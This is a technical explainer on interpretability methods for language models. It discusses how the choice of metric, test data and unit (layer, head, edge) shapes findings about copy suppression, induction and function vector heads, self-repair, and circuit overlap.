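Head 10.7 looks harmful by logit difference on IOI, where it lowers the logit of the right name, but useful by loss on more general text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and found that removing it raises the model's average loss. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. On IOI that word is the right answer, but after "All's fair in love and" it is a second "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". The head also makes the model less overconfident.

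Even on ordinary text, the average hides a great deal. McDougall and colleagues found almost as many tokens on which the head does harm as tokens on which it helps. This affected their own estimate of how well they had explained it. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and calculated how much of its effect remained:

share explained = 1 − (mean KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (mean KL divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

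Measured by KL divergence, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The same calculation gave 82% with the average change in loss and 45% with the average absolute change in loss. In the plain average, a rise in loss on one token can offset a fall on another, but taking absolute values prevents this. KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, even if one of them comes next, whereas a change in that token's logit shows up fully in the loss. On the tokens where the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 73.3% of the head's effect by absolute change in loss, so the low overall figure of 45% comes mainly from the many tokens where the head does little.

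### When is it right to ignore head A?

Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that raises the logits of all names should not count as part of the IOI circuit, however important it is, because it has no role in choosing between Mary and John. If the researcher wants to explain that choice, the right measure leaves out head A, and probability would bring in irrelevant components.

The choice of prompts often rules out such a head anyway. A sentence about Mary and John should end in a name whether or not the second "John" is swapped, so head A would write much the same output in both runs, and patching it would have little or no effect on any measure. The choice of measure matters more for head A in ablation, which removes its output, or when the corrupted prompt should no longer end in a name.

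But many questions are about whether the model will output "Mary" at all. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, yet about half of its probability goes to words that are neither name. The logit difference therefore leaves out the main reason "Mary" doesn't get a high probability. Someone trying to predict the model's actual output, or to find out why it fails to produce a name, would need to include head A.

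Some components in real models affect confidence more than the choice of answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final layer. Entropy, −Σ P(j) × ln P(j), is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, so they add little to the logits directly. They act through the rescaling of the final stream to a standard size, which happens before the model computes the logits. The neurons make the stream longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. This pulls the logits closer together and makes the model less confident, while hardly changing the order of the tokens.

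To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, first letting the rescaling change in response and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including in a model with 7 billion parameters.

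Accuracy would show very little of this. Neither would direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that multiplies a component's output by the output matrix and ignores the change in scale. A logit difference measured by removing the neuron would show some of it, since shrinking all logits by 10% turns a difference of 3 into 2.7. Token frequency neurons, the other type that Stolfo and colleagues describe, match head A more closely. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is, so the logits of two equally common names would change by the same amount and the difference between them would stay the same.

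Switching to loss may not solve the problem. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of these confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium lowered output entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Reducing confidence raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong, so much of the effect can cancel in the average. To study confidence, researchers should record entropy directly or measure the loss separately on the tokens the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

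## Which attention heads drive learning from examples in the prompt?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo" without being told to name capitals and without any change to its weights. Two prominent studies disagree about which attention heads drive this ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attributed it to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attributed it to function vector heads. The two teams measured in-context learning differently, but Yin and Steinhardt also ran the older measure on their own models, so we can identify much of what caused the disagreement.

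### What an induction head does

An induction head helps a model continue text that has occurred before. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. The head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit for that token, which makes the model more likely to predict it. The head can find "Dursley" only because a head in an earlier layer has recorded, at each position, which token came just before.

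To find such heads, researchers give the model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of English is no help there, but from the second copy onwards an induction head can predict every token. Yin and Steinhardt used 50 random tokens, repeated once, and averaged over 1,000 such sequences:

induction score = mean attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy

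The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures only where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that strengthen them, and its search worked worse with a score based on attention alone than with one that included the head's output.

### The loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens

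Olsson and colleagues described two ways of measuring in-context learning. One is few-shot performance: put a few solved examples in the prompt and see how well the model does on a new case. The other is how far the loss falls as the model reads more of a text. They chose the loss because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Their score, with the sign turned round so that higher is better, is

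token-loss difference = mean loss at the 50th token − mean loss at the 500th token

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models over the course of training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference in average loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump. But it did appear in one-layer models when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match a token with the one before it.

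The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with this. Over that window, a model got better at finishing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because it now predicted another "Mrs Dursley".

The best evidence came from ablations in small models without MLPs, where almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One followed a sentence across English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines of the same category (such as "month, animal"), with about 65% of its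 attention on the correct positions. From this evidence they proposed, with many caveats, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

### How researchers find function vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a different candidate, a small set of heads that seem to carry a description of the task itself. Yin and Steinhardt looked for them as follows:

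1. Give the model many prompts for one task, each with ten solved examples and a new question, and average the head's output over those prompts. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing. The prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by ā, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

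In symbols, with p̃ for the shuffled prompt and y for the right answer:

function vector score = P(y | p̃, head output set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

Each head's final score is an average over prompts and tasks. The method is activation patching with probability as the measured quantity, except that the patched value is an average over many clean runs. Adding up the average outputs of the top-scoring heads gives the function vector for a task. Yin and Steinhardt added such vectors to the models' activations on shuffled prompts and recovered most of the lost accuracy in nearly all of their models.

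The induction score measures where a head attends in random text, while the function vector score measures how much the head improves answers to few-shot prompts. That gives function vector heads an advantage when the two kinds are compared on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt avoided the most obvious circularity by finding and testing the heads on separate tasks, but a head that helps with some few-shot tasks will probably help with others.

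### Twelve models and two observables

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. Their 45 tasks included antonyms, translation and picking the animal from a list. They used 26 tasks to compute function vector scores and the other 19 to measure accuracy, with 100 prompts per task. They ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating random heads. They also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text.

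In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. A typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function vector score. Ablating the top induction heads would therefore also remove some fairly strong function vector heads. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with a method they call exclusion. They removed induction heads but spared the top 2% by function vector score, then removed function vector heads but spared the top 2% by induction score.

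| Heads ablated, with exclusion | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the lead shrinks with size |
| Function vector heads | Large drop, and further ahead of induction heads in bigger models | Smaller than for induction heads in those models |

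In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation changed the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did.

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, including those that also score high as function vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. This fits earlier reports that induction heads matter for few-shot accuracy, but Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the heads that score high on both measures. Excluding these heads from the ablation can't by itself show whether they help because of their induction behaviour or because of something else they do. However, accuracy still fell sharply when Yin and Steinhardt ablated function vector heads and spared the top induction heads, so the effect of function vector heads does not depend on the overlap.

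They attribute the difference between their conclusion and earlier work to the metric, the correlation between the two head types, and model size. In their smallest model, for example, the two types mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. They consider the metric the most important reason, and their results support this. Exclusion changed how much induction heads seemed to matter for few-shot accuracy, but removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more with or without it. Induction heads mattered more only when the metric was switched to the token-loss difference.

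### Why the measures disagree

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three new models with a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one was grown during training by duplicating layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

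They also plotted the damage at every position in the text. With 9% of heads ablated in the standard model, losing function vector heads raised the loss more than losing induction heads did, even late in the text. But losing induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at an early token with the loss at a late one, because the harm kept growing with position. The harm from losing function vector heads soon levelled off, so most of it cancels in the subtraction. Suppose that one ablation raises the loss by 0.30 at the 50th token and by 0.32 at the 500th, while another raises it by 0.05 and 0.20. The first does more damage at both positions, but it shrinks the token-loss difference by only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the second.

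The same subtraction can make a model seem to get worse at in-context learning as it improves. In the runs that Kapl and colleagues followed, few-shot performance rose during training while the token-loss difference fell, because the models improved more on early tokens than on later ones. Olsson and colleagues had already found that, after the early jump, their score was about 0.4 for every model with more than one layer, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. The large models were better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score ignores. Large models are far better at few-shot learning, so a score that rates them no higher than a two-layer model is probably a poor guide to that ability.

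Another reason is that ordinary text repeats itself a lot. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict because it completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. These made up 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3%. A third model, trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying was not caused by training on fewer tokens.

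The altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt, such as naming a capital, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained it, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These scores are low, and the main comparison uses one training run per model, though two more pairs of runs and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

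The altered model, however, seemed to get worse during training when measured by the token-loss difference, while the ordinary model showed the familiar sudden jump. Şahin and colleagues then applied the same formula to the same models, but averaged only over tokens that copying could not predict. The jump disappeared from the ordinary model's curve, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

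Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, but no head changed from function vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues came close to doing this. In their altered model, only one of 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied. Function vector heads still developed, and the model's few-shot answers depended on them. Function vector heads can therefore develop without a sudden burst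 of strong induction heads, although weak ones may have helped.

### Was either study wrong?

The two studies mostly answered different questions, though both used the term "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues stated which kind they were measuring, and the later study does not undermine their ablations in small models. Yin and Steinhardt extended the result to larger models, where induction heads still mattered more for the token-loss difference. They recommend calling the quantity "token-loss difference" instead of "in-context learning score", the 2022 paper's term.

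Olsson and colleagues also mistakenly assumed that their score, the loss gap, tracked few-shot learning. They justified their choice partly by writing that general loss "on average correlates with these tasks", meaning few-shot tasks. The same correlation would have to hold for the loss gap, but in the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, the loss gap and few-shot learning moved in opposite directions. Many readers took the 2022 paper as an explanation of how models learn from worked examples, which relied on a link that nobody had tested.

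Induction heads still seem to contribute to few-shot learning, but a high induction score is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a head. In the models of Kapl and colleagues, ablating larger shares of induction heads lowered few-shot performance even when the top function vector heads were spared, and more so in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports that induction heads help turn the model's internal state towards the right label in few-shot classification. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than ablating random heads, which agrees with what Yin and Steinhardt found before they applied exclusion. Yet when Sabry and Belz mixed short repeated snippets into the training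 text, induction activity increased but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

Few-shot accuracy may cover several abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on a distinction between recognising which answers are possible and learning which input goes with which answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that the top function vector heads are similar across tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as capitals, but vary more across tasks that require understanding the text in the prompt. A study that used mostly knowledge tasks could therefore find a more consistent set of heads than one that used mostly text-understanding tasks.

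Accuracy can fail to distinguish heads that do different jobs in the same task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens. Ablating these heads lowers translation accuracy by the same amount as ablating function vector heads. But patching concept induction heads from one translation prompt into another changes which word the model translates, while patching function vector heads can change the language it answers in. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found heads that combine features of both types. When the answer to every example sum is one too high, these heads follow a pattern like induction but pass on the instruction to add one instead of a token.

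### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Yin and Steinhardt changed the score and also switched the test data from ordinary text to lists of solved examples. Şahin and colleagues showed that changing the tokens alone can reverse a conclusion. The test data are as much a part of the measured quantity as the formula is, so the same ablation can appear to have little effect on one set of inputs and a large effect on another.

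In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 very small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. On the training data, checking that a string had as many opening as closing parentheses always gave the same answer as checking that they were also properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings for which the two rules disagree, such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. They treated "not valid" as the correct answer, so a model that had learned the nesting rule would score 100% and one that only compared the numbers would score 0%.

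They ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the tokens so far. On new strings of the familiar kind, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On the unfamiliar strings, it rose substantially in some models and fell substantially in others. Some heads attended to the places where the nesting rule was broken, and models with such heads got worse after the ablation. Other heads switched what they attended to depending on how the string ended. These heads were also more common in models that followed the nesting rule, but models with them got better at applying the rule after the ablation, so the heads had been reducing accuracy.

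Across models, the effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at only 0.24. This may be partly because the score was accuracy, which misses changes in certainty. Every model got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so accuracy on them varied too little for a strong correlation to be likely. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Not every ablation has effects that are hidden on familiar data. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, ablating the heads that tracked sentence structure left behaviour on unfamiliar sentences essentially unchanged.

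Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that a mechanism does nothing. The same caution applies to Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing many induction heads from large models does no more harm than removing random heads. They showed this for 19 tasks, with ten correctly solved examples in each prompt. Models might depend on induction heads much more with other prompts.

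## Do layers, heads and edges give the same account of a model?

Most of the comparisons so far divided the model into attention heads and changed the observable or the test data. Changing the partition can also reverse a conclusion, even when the model, prompts and observable stay the same.

### Two heads that cancel out

Suppose one head in a layer adds 3.0 to the logit difference, another adds −2.8, and the rest add nothing. Suppose also that changes in this layer don't affect later parts of the model.

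| Part removed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Head A | −3.0 |
| Head B | +2.8 |
| All attention heads in the layer | −0.2 |

Suppose head A in a layer adds 3.0 and head B subtracts 2.8, so the layer adds 0.2 in total. A researcher who ablates one layer at a time would rank this layer below one whose only active head adds 0.5, while a researcher who ablates single heads would find two very influential ones. Both are right, because the layer's effect is the sum of its heads' effects. But the individual effects can't be recovered from the sum. A total of 0.2 could come from two strong heads that oppose each other or from twelve heads that do almost nothing. These cases would differ on new prompts. If another kind of sentence activates only head A, the layer with the opposing heads will add 3.0.

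Researchers can also miss effects when they use a fine partition. If twelve heads each add 0.25, the layer adds 3.0, but a researcher who counts only effects of at least 0.5 would detect none of the heads.

Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains two heads with opposite effects on the IOI task, the name mover 10.0 and the negative name mover 10.7. Wang and colleagues found both with path patching, which replaces what a head sends along chosen routes, here those that reach the output without passing through other heads. Replacing 10.0's signal with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names lowered the logit difference, and doing the same for 10.7 raised it. A layer-level score can hide the two heads even if they don't cancel exactly, because any such score subtracts one head's effect from the other's.

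The MLPs in the same model show the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP except the first and still get good performance on the task, but the model could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. Testing these MLPs one at a time would suggest that the model doesn't need them. Similarly, in factual recall, patching single layers gave a weaker signal than patching windows of layers.

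### When later parts compensate

In real models, later parts often react to an ablation, so a head's direct effect differs from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in a logit when only the head's own contribution to the final stream changes. The total effect also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later parts. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, describes how to measure both. For the direct effect, researchers run the model normally and swap in the ablated output only at the end. For the total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, they swap it in where the head writes it, so that every later part reads the altered stream.

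Self-repair is the name for later changes that make up for a removed part. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

In one example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

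In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of effect for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution, since the ablation might also break later layers that rely on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. In one example, after they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

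Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly through later layers. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore miss the early ones, and ranking them by total effect would underrate middle layers that other layers can compensate for.

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

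"Repair" can also be a misleading name, since a fall in damage doesn't always mean that another part has taken over the job. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often account for much of the compensation.

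The rescaling of the final stream, through which entropy neurons act, can also produce self-repair. If S is the size of the stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards, then for a head with no later layers to respond to it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the old scale to the new, S/S′, is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though the outputs of the other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

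They also tested individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less worrying for circuit research than it sounds. Researchers only need to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if an ablation shows only part of their effect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is partial, but less reassuring for narrow tasks such as IOI, where backup heads almost fully made up for the loss of the name movers. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete in such cases and that borderline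 heads may be misclassified.

Grouping heads by function has a similar problem. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated, on text more general than the IOI prompts, so "backup" describes what these heads do on the IOI prompts rather than in general.

### What each unit can show

Mueller and colleagues surveyed the units that researchers use and concluded that the best choice depends on the purpose of the study. Their main points about each unit are as follows:

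| Unit | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, or its attention or MLP part | Roughly where the model handles some information; there are few enough to test with slow methods | How the layer encodes and uses the information; interventions often have side effects |
| Attention head | How the model combines information from several tokens | The full range of the head's jobs, since most heads have several |
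| Neuron | The effect of a single number, which researchers can test one by one | A clean concept, since many neurons respond to unrelated inputs |
| Set of neurons | Concepts that the model spreads over several neurons | The best set, since n neurons form 2ⁿ sets, too many to search |
| Subspace (several directions together) | An intermediate result spread across many neurons, such as whether one number exceeds another | Usually, anything the researcher did not think to look for |
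| Direction | Often a single concept that a person can name | What the model itself uses, if the method that found the direction introduced errors of its own |

Mueller and colleagues think layers, heads or neurons may be enough for finding where in a model something happens. They suggest subspaces for testing a definite hypothesis about how the model does a task. For explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, they recommend starting with learned directions if there is enough computing power to find them. Directions may still be too simple for some concepts. For example, models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

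They also recommend layers as a starting point for finer work. This saves a lot of computation, but a researcher who looks only inside layers with a large effect would miss heads A and B. Checking at least some of the apparently idle layers head by head would reduce that risk.

### Which layers can a model do without?

Several studies have found that removing deep layers, those closer to the output, barely lowers a language model's test scores. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, examined whether this result depends on how researchers score the model. They removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, in three ways. The first compared the likelihoods the model gave to the answer options. The second scored the likelihood of a continuation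 token by token. The third had the model write until it reached a final answer.

Under both likelihood protocols, removing the earliest layers did the most damage, and removing most of the others had little effect. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance. The models and questions were the same, so the difference comes from the protocol.

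Results from other tests were consistent with this, although those tests also changed the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Song and colleagues scored answers by likelihood. Removing early layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, or up to 50 on a second version of the score, but removing middle and late layers made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models wrote out their solutions. Qwen3-8B was highly sensitive to the removal of certain layers, such as 6, 23 and 35, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

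Song and colleagues conclude that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning, but the evidence for deep layers is mixed. When LLaMA-3.1-8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, they found the greatest sensitivity in the early and middle layers.

Another possible explanation is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. Suppose removing a layer causes one fatal error per hundred tokens. A test of a single token would barely show this, but only about 13% of 200-token solutions would be free of such errors. The layer would look essential for reasoning even if it only made each prediction slightly more reliable. Consistent with this explanation, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B clearly changed the prediction at the current token but had very little effect on predictions at later tokens. These layers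 seem to refine the next word more than they prepare information for later use. Skipping them could still harm later text when the model generates its own, because a badly chosen word becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

Song and colleagues also removed single heads. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing certain heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points each, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so several losses of 60 points cannot add up to the loss for the layer. Unlike contributions to a logit difference, these losses don't show how much of the layer's effect comes from each head. The pattern was very different in a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Removing single heads from three of its layers lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, whereas removing whole layers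 lowered it by 60 points or more in the worst cases. Some of that gap may come from the MLPs, which are removed with a layer but not with a single head.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

Researchers can divide a model more finely by studying its edges, the connections through which one part reads what an earlier part wrote to the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B, for example, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, but more than 80,000 edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding two circuits with different edges means that the model uses two different mechanisms.

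The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. The rule was always the same, but the words came from four bands of frequency in the training data. The researchers matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that mixed all four. For each of the five models and five conditions, they extracted a circuit three times from newly sampled prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

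They found the circuits with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for deleting unneeded edges. In the four larger models, each circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. When they removed a circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to nearly zero in all five models.

The circuits looked specialised, in that circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. But a same-band overlap of 0.385 means that two ACDC runs on the same kind of words found very different edges.

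Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition helped only with that condition. They began with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and measured the gain in accuracy on each:

transfer efficiency = mean gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

Transfer efficiency is the accuracy gain on other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. A value of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03. The supposedly specialised edges therefore helped with nearly any word.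 Most were also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three extractions.

The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most half a percentage point. This test doesn't depend on the ACDC circuits, so it is separate evidence that the model handles common and rare words the same way here.

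### How large is the shared core?

The size and performance of the shared part depend on how many conditions an edge must appear in. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Including edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in all models above 70 million parameters. A researcher who used only the stricter definition might conclude that larger models rely more on separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead suggest that larger models offer more alternative routes for the same computation, so ACDC picks different ones each time and fewer edges appear in every circuit.

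A circuit's score also depends on what researchers keep when they test it. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. An edge-level test keeps that edge and replaces the signals on the other 99 with their values from a corrupted prompt. A source-level test keeps all 100, because the head is the source of a selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe source-level testing as the usual practice in circuit research.

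For the core common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged across models from 12% to 62% in the edge-level test and from 51% to 99% in the source-level test. The gap between the tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy was about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. The 85-point gap applies only to this strict core, which leaves out many edges the model needs, and not to the complete circuits.

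A high source-level score still shows that the selected heads and MLPs, with all their outgoing connections, are nearly enough for the task. It is misleading as evidence that the selected edges are enough. It would also hide most differences between two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently.

### Could the tests have missed real specialisation?

Edges specific to one condition did help slightly more on that condition, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this advantage comes from ablating the remaining edges with values from a corrupted prompt. It vanished when they used zeros instead, but adding the edges then hardly improved accuracy in the three largest models, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. With average values, the advantage was no longer significant,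 although the measured gap in those three models was larger than with corrupted-prompt values, at 0.05 to 0.07. These checks leave open a small amount of real specialisation, but the broad transfer between bands is much better supported.

The researchers also built a positive control, a case where they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt's content and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. The researchers used the six of these in which ablating attention heads damaged copying but not memory, and ablating MLPs damaged memory but not copying.

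The same procedure clearly detected the difference on these models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (transfer efficiency −0.056). The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that are almost entirely separate, but this is much easier than detecting two that share most of their parts in a large pretrained model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the control does not show that their method would detect naturally occurring competition between mechanisms.

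The researchers repeated the main tests on a grammar task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject when a nearer noun had the opposite number. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% across the three bands they could match for word length, and edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant own-band advantage, of 0.019. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so that pattern may be specific to copying. They did not repeat the source-level comparison, so the inflation figures come from one task.

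The study covers one family of models, two tasks, one way of varying the input, and mainly one algorithm for finding circuits. A second algorithm was also tried on the copying task, and although it chose substantially different edges, there was again no consistent own-band advantage. The estimates of overlap are imprecise because each condition had only three extractions, and the smallest model was too poor at copying for its results to be strong evidence. The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

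ACDC also keeps or deletes an edge at every token position at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for common and rare words, the circuits would appear to transfer better than they do. The researchers also did not test for specialised directions inside a head or MLP. They therefore claim only that different edges are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ, and accept that some differences between circuits may be real.

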